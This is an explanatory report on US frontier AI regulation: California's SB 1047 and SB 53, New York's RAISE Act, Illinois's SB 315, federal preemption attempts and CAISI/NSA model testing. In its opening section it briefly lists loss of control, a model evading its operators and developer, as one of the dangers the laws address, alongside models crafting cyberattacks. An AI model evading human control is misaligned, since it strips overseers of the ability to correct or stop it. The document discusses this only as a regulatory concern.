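# Industry Resistance to Frontier AI Regulation and the Claim That Security Requirements Are Not Regulation

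## What counts as regulation of frontier AI, and what counts as a security requirement?

Frontier AI regulation consists of the enacted and proposed laws that govern the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. In the United States, most of it comes from the states. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted such a law, while Congress has produced only bills and drafts. AI developers, their investors and their trade groups have lobbied against many of these rules. Meanwhile, several of the largest developers have agreed to let a federal body test their models before release. Officials describe this testing as a security measure, not regulation.

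Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, shows why the distinction between regulation and security requirements needs some care. In the order, dated June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for signals intelligence and the defense of classified networks, responsible for deciding which AI models have especially advanced cyber capabilities. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Under the same section's last clause, however, nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Security agencies therefore have a role before release, although the government's position is that nobody needs its permission. Whether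 the two are consistent depends partly on how "regulation" and "security requirement" are defined.

### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, but a law needs a more precise definition. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The law's heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

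The federal order relies on tested capability instead. The NSA's director sets the threshold with the help of a classified benchmarking process, and a model above it is a "covered frontier model." Under the order, a company has to ask the government whether its model is covered, whereas California's legislature wants definitions that outsiders can verify and that let a company work out before training whether the law will apply to it.

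Why single these models out at all? Ordinary software can do a lot of damage when it fails, but its makers usually know what they built it to do. A general-purpose model can turn out to have skills that nobody set out to give it, and three dangers come up again and again:

- **Cyberattacks.** A model that can find flaws in software can also help to exploit them, and in April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found hundreds of vulnerabilities in critical US systems and crafted attacks against them, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*.
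- **Biological weapons.** A model with expert knowledge of biology could help a person who lacks that knowledge to make or release a pathogen.
- **Loss of control.** A model that acts on its own could evade the control of the people who run it, including its developer.

California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition excludes harm from information that people could readily get elsewhere.

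The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the treatment of covered frontier models with that of dual-use technologies. This older federal category includes sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics, which have both civilian and military uses.

### The instruments

The tools governments have for influencing AI developers differ in when they take effect and in what happens to a company that refuses to comply.

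A transparency duty makes a company disclose what it is doing. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it deploys the model, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law gives California a good deal of information but no power to approve or refuse a model.

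A mandatory audit adds an outside check on what the company discloses. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the first US law requiring one, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors will compare each company with its own published commitments (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so the audit will be about as demanding as those commitments are.

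When a company needs a licence, it may not act until the government agrees. Running a nuclear power plant in the United States, for example, requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. No US statute requires a licence to release an AI model. Some AI proposals do include licensing, but sometimes for auditors rather than models. The draft Great American AI Act would have the federal government license the organizations that audit developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

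Liability applies after harm has occurred. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network and wiped its records, the hospital might sue the developer for negligence, and a court would decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. No official would need to have examined the model beforehand. The civil penalties in SB 53 differ because a company can owe them for violating the statute even if nobody was harmed.

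A voluntary testing agreement binds only the companies that sign it. On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before public release. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the announcement as *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

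An export control restricts sending listed goods or technology abroad, or releasing them to foreign nationals. For example, the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page reports that the department authorized G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, one in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each. The sale needed permission, so this is also a licence, and its main ground is national security. The restriction on foreign nationals matters more for an AI model than for chips, because a developer that opens a model to the public opens it to customers and staff of every nationality.

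A procurement condition works through the government's own spending. In July 2025 Trump signed three AI orders, one of which targeted ideological bias in the AI tools the government uses, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders*. A developer can ignore such a condition only if it is willing to give up selling to federal agencies, and the federal government is a large customer to lose.

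### Three meanings of "clearance"

Security clearance also belongs on the list of instruments, but the term has three meanings in this debate that are easy to confuse.

A personnel clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information. A facility clearance is its decision that a company is fit to have access to classified work and, if the government also approves the company's safeguards, to keep classified material on its premises. In AI testing, an engineer would ordinarily need a personnel clearance to read the classified results of a cyber test, and the company would need a facility clearance with approved storage to keep a copy. Neither clearance determines whether the company may sell its model.

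Preclearance, meaning government approval of a particular model before its release, does settle that, because it amounts to a licence. In May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* mentioned reports that the administration was considering "pre-clearance of new models." The order Trump signed four weeks later disclaims any mandatory preclearance.

People still disagree about what the government has been doing since. In July a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases. The same report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was deciding which companies and other bodies could have the newest models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result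 a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders cannot easily check either description against the rules. The administration finalized its voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Who is involved

States have done most of the legislating. Their three frontier laws have nearly identical definitions and enforcement mechanisms, according to *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, from MultiState's newsletter on state legislation. Other states may follow. Virginia has told its officials to study whether independent verification bodies would work, according to DLA Piper.

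Congress could set one rule for the whole country. The Congressional Research Service lists a bill, H.R. 6356, that would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment. Congress could also stop states from regulating AI through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The law firm Pillsbury reports that a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress would preempt certain state AI laws for a limited period.

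The White House acts mainly through executive orders, which direct federal agencies and cannot create new legal powers over private companies. Collin Hogue-Spears, a director at the software security company Black Duck, argues in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that voluntary review is therefore the "legal ceiling" until Congress acts. This is one executive's interpretation rather than a court ruling. The executive branch can also take sides in court. According to Pillsbury, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the developer xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

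CAISI does the unclassified testing but has no power to block a model's release. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Joe Biden, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name. It made its first agreements in 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, and has since renegotiated them. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. According to NIST, developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, because testers learn little about a model's capabilities when it refuses to answer.

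CAISI is also small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. By then CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said it had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the story worry about political influence over its findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and money. In September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," and the center's full name is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Most of the documents in this dispute predate the change and call it CAISI.

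The NSA handles the classified side. It designates covered frontier models, and a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 assigned its AI Security Center to help companies protect data centers and advanced AI technology, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The AI developers, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, have not acted as a bloc. While xAI was suing Colorado, OpenAI endorsed using the pattern shared by state frontier laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach called "reverse federalism," and asked policymakers to give CAISI more money.

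Investors in frontier AI developers have their own interests, and some are also the developers' suppliers or competitors. Microsoft holds a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic. A venture capital firm such as Andreessen Horowitz backs many younger companies, and may worry more about a rule that burdens small developers than about one that applies only to the largest. Trade groups such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress lobby for many technology companies, and can oppose a bill in general terms while individual members stay silent or even support it.

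### Two separate questions

The terms are confusing partly because "licence" and "audit" describe what a government can make a company do, while "security" describes the government's reason. A single rule can fit both descriptions. California's legislature cited AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as grounds for SB 53, which makes large developers explain how they protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. People generally call that law regulation. CAISI's focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons overlaps heavily with California's concerns, but the Commerce Department calls CAISI's work national security testing. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the center in 2025, he complained that censorship and regulations had long operated "under the guise of national security," according to the trade publication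 MeriTalk.

This leaves two separate questions. The first is whether the companies resist particular duties, the governments that impose them, or binding rules of any kind. The second is whether labeling a rule "security" changes what it does, especially to a company that would prefer not to comply.

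## How have AI companies fought and reshaped state laws on frontier models?

The best evidence of what AI companies dislike in a frontier AI law is the signed letters they wrote objecting to California's SB 1047 while legislators were still rewriting it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws with lighter duties and, for the most expensive models, far smaller fines. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but supported the Illinois law.

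### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing power. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

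Before training a model, a developer had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol set out how the developer would test for dangerous capabilities and when it would order a shutdown. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm," such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million in damage, or mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon. If the risk of such a harm was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model.

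The bill also required yearly outside audits starting in 2026 and a report to the attorney general within 72 hours of a safety incident. It required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check the identity of any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For the cheapest model covered by the main definition, the maximum fines would be about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also ask a court to make a developer comply before anything had gone wrong.

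The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) agreed with Wiener that no developer would need a license to train or release a model, but its own June amendments came close to requiring one. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model, so an auditor could have blocked a release by withholding the certificate. The final text kept the yearly audit but dropped the certificate.

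### What the companies wrote

TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce all opposed the bill. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website with a form letter for voters to send, and Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organized a letter from young companies. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that every major AI company either was lobbying against the bill or belonged to a trade group that was. In their own letters, the companies objected to quite different things.

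Google told legislators it was opposed unless they amended the bill. Google and Meta argued that the rules should focus on people who exploit AI systems to do harm, not the developers, according to Newsday.

In June, Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, sent the company's letter, which complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist," the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported. His objection was that nobody had agreed on benchmarks for the bill's safety tests, and he had a point about the state of the science. The bill let each developer choose its own tests, but a developer that chose in good faith could still be sued for allegedly failing to take reasonable care.

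Sherman also warned that developers would stop releasing open models because they would be liable for scenarios they could not prevent, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). Meta had more at stake than most of its rivals because it was publishing its Llama models for anyone to download and modify, and a company can't recall a model once others have copied it.

The longest letter, dated August 2, came from Jaikumar Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz (2024). Much of it concerned start-ups and criminal penalties, but his more basic objection was to regulating developers before they sell anything. He wrote that technology rules in the United States usually apply once a product reaches consumers, and that federal law already makes it a crime to create a bioweapon or carry out a large cyberattack. (Those laws punish attackers but don't require anyone to check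 beforehand whether a model would help them.) He also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it would heavily burden interstate commerce and bring California almost no benefit.

In OpenAI's letter of August 21, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon said little about the bill's duties but objected to a state imposing them (OpenAI, 2024). One section is headed "National security matters should be regulated at the federal level." Kwon argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks belong with the federal agencies that have the expertise, including the Commerce Department, the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies. He also argued that if states competed for the few people who understand these risks, every agency would end up with less expertise. He was content for states to deal with deepfakes, bias in hiring, and the building of data centers and power plants.

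This is an early use of security as an argument against state regulation. Its weak point was the federal alternative, because much of what Kwon pointed to was voluntary or unfinished, such as companies' commitments to the White House, international declarations, and bills that Congress had not passed. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill," according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, but Kwon did object to the attorney general and a new state board overseeing the safety protocols. He didn't identify anything wrong with the protocols themselves.

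On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom and reached the opposite conclusion from much the same premise. In the letter from Anthropic (2024), he accepted that catastrophic risks relate to national security and might in theory be best handled federally. But he did not expect Congress to act in time, and he thought California could borrow from the guidance of the federal AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called.

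Anthropic initially opposed the bill. In July, Hank Dempsey, who led the company's state policy work, told the Assembly that Anthropic would support it only if legislators made a long list of changes (Anthropic, 2024). He proposed that the state require every large developer to publish a safety plan, without prescribing its contents, and punish companies that lied about their plans. If defects in a plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. Dempsey justified this liability by arguing that a developer can train a model to refuse, whereas a laptop maker can't realistically stop a terrorist from using a laptop.

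Anthropic got perhaps half of what it wanted. Legislators dropped a planned Frontier Model Division, cut a section on uniform pricing and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. They kept the customer checks and the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. Amodei concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," but said the company was not certain.

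### Jail, start-ups and shutdowns

Several of the loudest disputes were about what the bill actually said, and on those neither side was consistently right.

Y Combinator claimed in its letter that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." Wiener (2024) replied that this was categorically false. The bill at the time required developers to certify facts about a model's risks under penalty of perjury, and perjury requires a knowing lie, so a bad prediction would not have sent anyone to prison. Ramaswamy was still right that the bill exposed developers to some criminal liability, and an officer might understandably hesitate to swear to the likely "magnitude" of a harm that had never occurred. Legislators removed the perjury clause in August (SiliconANGLE, 2024), and the enforcement section of the final text provides only for civil suits.

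Wiener also said repeatedly that the bill did not cover start-ups, but its exemption was for cheaper models, not for start-ups. A two-year-old company that spent $150 million on computing power for one training run could have been covered. Ramaswamy pointed out that several of his firm's start-ups had raised well over $100 million, but they would not necessarily spend that much on one model, and Newsday reported that no existing system had reached the threshold as of July 2024. His complaint about fine-tuning was stronger, because the summer text set no minimum cost for it. Legislators later added the $10 million floor. He overstated the problem, though, when he claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. Fine-tuning made a company a developer only if it used a large amount of computing power.

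People who work with open models feared that the shutdown duty would force a developer to keep a "kill switch" in copies it no longer controlled. Wiener replied that the duty stopped once a model left the developer's possession. Ramaswamy had correctly read the definition, which covered modified and copied versions only if the developer controlled them but put no such limit on the original model. The final text includes the missing words, "controlled by a developer."

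Wiener understated the reach of his bill's liability provisions. He told the investors that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. Under the final text, the attorney general could seek a fine over an imminent threat, and a court order even if no harm had occurred. Amodei, who by then mildly favored the bill, still listed this power among his concerns.

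The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom on September 6 to veto the bill, saying that it demanded unrealistic guarantees and imposed liability "regardless of culpability." By then, this described the bill poorly. An earlier draft had required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, but most of the main duties in the final text required reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases.

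### The veto and SB 53

Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, also opposed the bill. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from the state. Kwon quoted her letter in his own.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. His stated concern was which models it covered, according to Foley & Lardner (2024), and he argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. The investors had argued nearly the opposite, since they wanted fewer models covered. The lobbying may well have made a veto easier, but Newsom's explanation doesn't show that he accepted the companies' main arguments. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who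 believes in oversight of massive corporations.

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, and Newsom signed it that September. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with high revenue, which largely answered the argument about start-ups. The law doesn't require a shutdown capability or outside audits, and it doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model. The largest fine is $1 million per violation.

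The provisions that remained in SB 53 look much like Anthropic's July 2024 proposal. Each company decides what goes into its safety plan, and the state can penalize it for misleading the public. Dempsey had also suggested the same 15-day deadline for reporting an incident. The resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic's letter was the source, and the law omits shared liability after a catastrophe, which Dempsey called the core of the proposal. Anthropic still endorsed SB 53.

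In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) urged California to avoid duplicating what it had already agreed to elsewhere. The company had announced that it intended to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI models, and it had committed to letting CAISI evaluate its models for capabilities that bear on national security. A year earlier, Kwon had argued that security was the federal government's job. Now OpenAI was citing a voluntary federal security test as a reason for California to require less. But CAISI's tests overlap only partly with what California was asking for. They measure what a model can do, and they don't oblige a company to publish a safety plan or tell California about an incident.

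### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its sponsors were State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, whose later run for Congress drew heavy spending from the AI industry. Governor Kathy Hochul used nearly all her allotted time to decide on the bill. She then opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, according to City & State New York (2025). She reportedly threatened a veto if legislators rejected it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

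New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it afterward. Hochul signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025 and the amended version on March 27, 2026. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the old and new fines, and Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives the original threshold.

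| Provision | As passed, June 2025 | Final version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | More than $100 million spent in total on training compute | More than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above 10^26 operations |
| Safety plan | Publish before releasing a model | Publish, but not necessarily before release; explain how the company will handle various risks |
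| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Largest fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outside audit | Accounts differ | None, according to MultiState |
| Oversight | Attorney general can seek penalties | New office in the Department of Financial Services added |

The fines fell by 90 percent. For the smallest company that the main requirements could cover, one with $500 million in annual revenue, a first fine would now be at most 0.2 percent of that revenue.

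Sources disagree about whether New York's final law requires an audit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights writes that the legislature passed an audit requirement that was dropped during months of negotiation with "heavy industry influence." The Springfield Business Journal describes New York as requiring one audit, when a developer grew large enough for the law to apply. MultiState agrees with NYU that the final text has no audit requirement, and says it also lacks the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

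Legislators won some concessions after Hochul's opening offer, including keeping the 72-hour deadline, which is a fifth of the time California allows. The new office can also write rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and large developers will help pay for it. The office could use that power to make the law more demanding later without another vote in the legislature. The law firm Cooley's comparison of the two statutes, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), adds that New York requires disclosures about a developer's ownership that California does not.

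Ramaswamy had complained that nothing in SB 1047 tied its duties to California. The final RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed or operated in New York. MultiState thinks this limit may help the law survive a legal challenge.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law

Illinois's SB 315 passed the state House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). It builds on the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws, mainly by adding a yearly independent audit, which SB 53 lacks and New York's final law left out. It also strengthens internal channels for employees to report concerns, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million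 for a first violation and $3 million after that, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

TechNet opposed the bill's audit requirement, though OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee in May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them, Capitol News Illinois reported.

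Anthropic's support is easier to explain. In his 2024 letter to Newsom, Amodei named outside auditors as one way to regulate a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules. The Illinois audit also suits a company that already has a safety plan, because it holds a developer only to its own commitments. SB 1047's auditor would have had to judge whether a developer was taking reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. That is a much more open question, so Linero's objection would have been stronger against that bill.

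OpenAI had moved further. A third state with the same definitions helped its "reverse federalism" campaign for a national standard. Complying would also cost relatively little extra, since a company can reuse most of its California safety plan in Illinois. SB 315 reserves AI regulation to the state, so Chicago can't add its own rules.

A less flattering explanation is that an audit costs a large developer a smaller share of its revenue than it costs a smaller rival. That could matter to a company just above $500 million in revenue, but the law exempts smaller developers from the audit, so the requirement can't do much to keep new competitors out.

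### What the companies kept out of the law

None of the three enacted laws includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement, customer checks, ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, or fines tied to training cost. Most of these provisions were still in the bill when it reached Newsom. Lobbying narrowed them during 2024, the veto stopped them, and legislators in all three states then worked from a text that had never included them. The new laws go further than SB 1047 in one respect, by allowing fines against a company that breaks its own safety plan even if nobody was hurt or in imminent danger.

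| Law | Outside audit | Largest fines | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Yearly from 2026 | 10%, then 30% of training compute cost | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (California) | None | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | None | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

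The requirements for safety plans and incident reports survived in all of these laws, perhaps because the leading companies had already accepted safety plans in principle. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks by the summer of 2024. A legal duty still adds to a voluntary plan, because the state can penalize a company that misleads the public about its safety plan or test results. Amodei had told Newsom that nothing stopped companies from doing this.

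The law firm Crowell & Moring considers the three laws essentially a national framework, while Skadden calls them part of an emerging patchwork. Many in the industry want Congress to override them, but it has not done so. From January, a developer that operates in both California and New York will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to New York, so it will seldom benefit from the 15 days that California allows.

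## Why do AI companies want federal law to override state law, and how far have they got?

AI companies want one set of rules for the whole country, and many of them want Congress to stop states from adding their own, but by December 2026 they had neither. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. A second attempt to block state laws failed that December, and the executive order that followed cannot repeal a state law. One of the sponsors of the most promising House bill now wants it to leave stricter state laws in force.

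Congress could preempt state laws in several ways. It could block them and put nothing in their place. It could set federal duties and forbid states to go further, which critics call a ceiling. Or it could set a floor, which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. A floor doesn't give companies a single set of rules, because each state can still require more.

### The case for one rulebook

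A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. It can't realistically train a separate version for each state, so if one large state sets requirements for training, customers in the other 49 get a product built to rules made by legislators they never voted for. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a similar argument for a federal bill in June 2026. According to Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development*, they wrote that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines" and that innovators should not have "to navigate dozens of legal regimes."

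That argument is reasonable for state laws in general but weaker against the frontier laws, because there is little evidence that they conflict. Only California's is in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January. Bullock, a legal researcher who wants a federal law, describes the transparency provisions of all three as "substantially identical" in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). New York's shorter reporting deadline and Illinois's audit give a developer more to do, but no state forbids what another requires. A company can write one safety plan, report every incident within 72 hours and hire one auditor. Filing the same papers in three states is extra work, but not much for a company with $500 million in revenue.

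The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. When it published that count in November, governors had signed only one of the three frontier laws, SB 53, so nearly all of the 131 must have dealt with something else.

The campaign's best-known number comes from the same analysis, in which Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so more than nine-tenths of the figure isn't a compliance cost. The revenue estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity.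 If state laws slow adoption by half as much as Wagener assumes, roughly half of that revenue disappears. He was also estimating the effect of a ten-year pause on state AI rules (S&P Global, 2025), so the number is a poor guide to what frontier laws cost.

Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, warns in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that a patchwork of state laws diverts developers' resources from safety, "especially at start-ups and small companies." But the state frontier laws reserve their main duties for large developers. The complaint applies better to other state laws, such as those on algorithmic discrimination, which can cover a business that only uses AI to screen job applicants.

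President Trump has cited competition with China and presented preemption as a national security imperative, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. Advocates of preemption also feared that state laws would slow a boom in AI investment. But if rules slow American developers, federal rules will slow them too. An audit, for example, takes as long under a federal law as under a state one. The argument about China therefore supports light rules, whether federal or state, and uniform rules would only avoid duplicated work. None of the three frontier laws gives a state the power to delay a release.

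A better argument for federal control is that federal experts have access to classified information. Lehane writes that states should not manage significant national security risks, or conduct technical reviews suited to federal experts with "access to classified systems." A state would have worse information than the federal government for deciding whether a model was too good at hacking, but no state makes that judgment under the frontier laws.

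Bullock makes a more practical version of the argument. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their own auditors, and the statute gives the state no explicit power to write rules for the auditors. He expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. He also complains that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a "barebones" safety plan, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one. The federal government has far more experience with complicated rules of this kind. These are good reasons for Congress to pass a law, but they don't explain why that law would have to override the state laws.

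### Federal testing in place of state law

In March 2025, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in its submission to the White House, which was then preparing an AI action plan. Developers would share knowledge of their models with the federal government and in return get relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures.

OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom applied the same idea to California. It asked the state to treat a developer as complying with state rules if the developer had signed a safety agreement with a federal body such as CAISI or joined the European Union's code of practice.

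This would have spared developers duplicated work and left the testing to people who can see classified information. California would have given up a good deal, because it is not a party to CAISI's agreements and could not have enforced one or objected if the developer later withdrew. SB 53, which Newsom signed the next month, concedes much less. Under it, a state office may accept a federal standard for reporting incidents if that standard is about as strict as California's.

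### Two defeats in Congress and an executive order

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, led the first serious attempt in Congress to override state AI laws. His provision in the 2025 budget bill would have banned state and local regulation of AI for ten years. Bullock says it would have spared general laws that also apply to AI, but would have replaced the AI-specific ones with "essentially nothing." The Senate removed the provision on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1. That margin probably overstates the opposition, since senators have little reason to defend a provision that has already lost, but it clearly lacked a majority.

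The idea came back in November, when Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). House Republican leaders tried to put preemption in the annual defense bill. A coalition of technology companies and the White House's AI chief backed them (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*). On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it.

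The proposal again included no federal rules to replace the state ones, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). Some lawmakers feared that banning state laws without replacing them would let deepfakes and AI-assisted scams spread unchecked. StateScoop reported that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called the measure "a subsidy to Big Tech." Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* concludes that having little or no AI regulation is politically impossible. That seems right for Congress in 2025, and the bills that followed all offered federal duties in exchange for overriding state law.

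Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of a federal broadband program that funds purposes other than building networks. Neither measure repeals a state law, which stays in force until a court blocks it or the state drops it to get the money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

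The White House can still put pressure on legislators. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, sponsored a frontier AI bill in 2026. The administration called it "unfixable" in a letter, and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later unseated a state senator. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, signed SB 5, a broad AI law, even though CCIA had asked him to veto it, arguing that it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment."

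On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt state rules. It contained recommendations but no bill text. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed it. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen said its only "meaningfully binding provision" was preemption. Even lobbyists for technology companies doubted the framework would pass soon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists* (2026). Joel Richard, whose clients include Apple, said it lacked the details needed to write a law and that Republicans disagreed among themselves about liability for harm from AI.

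### Reverse federalism

OpenAI has meanwhile pursued a slower route, which it calls reverse federalism. Under this approach, states act first, passing matching laws until those laws amount to a national standard in practice. Congress can then write the shared text into federal law.

Lehane says the matching laws should require a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He thinks the size of California, New York and Illinois will make it easier for Congress to adopt the same approach.

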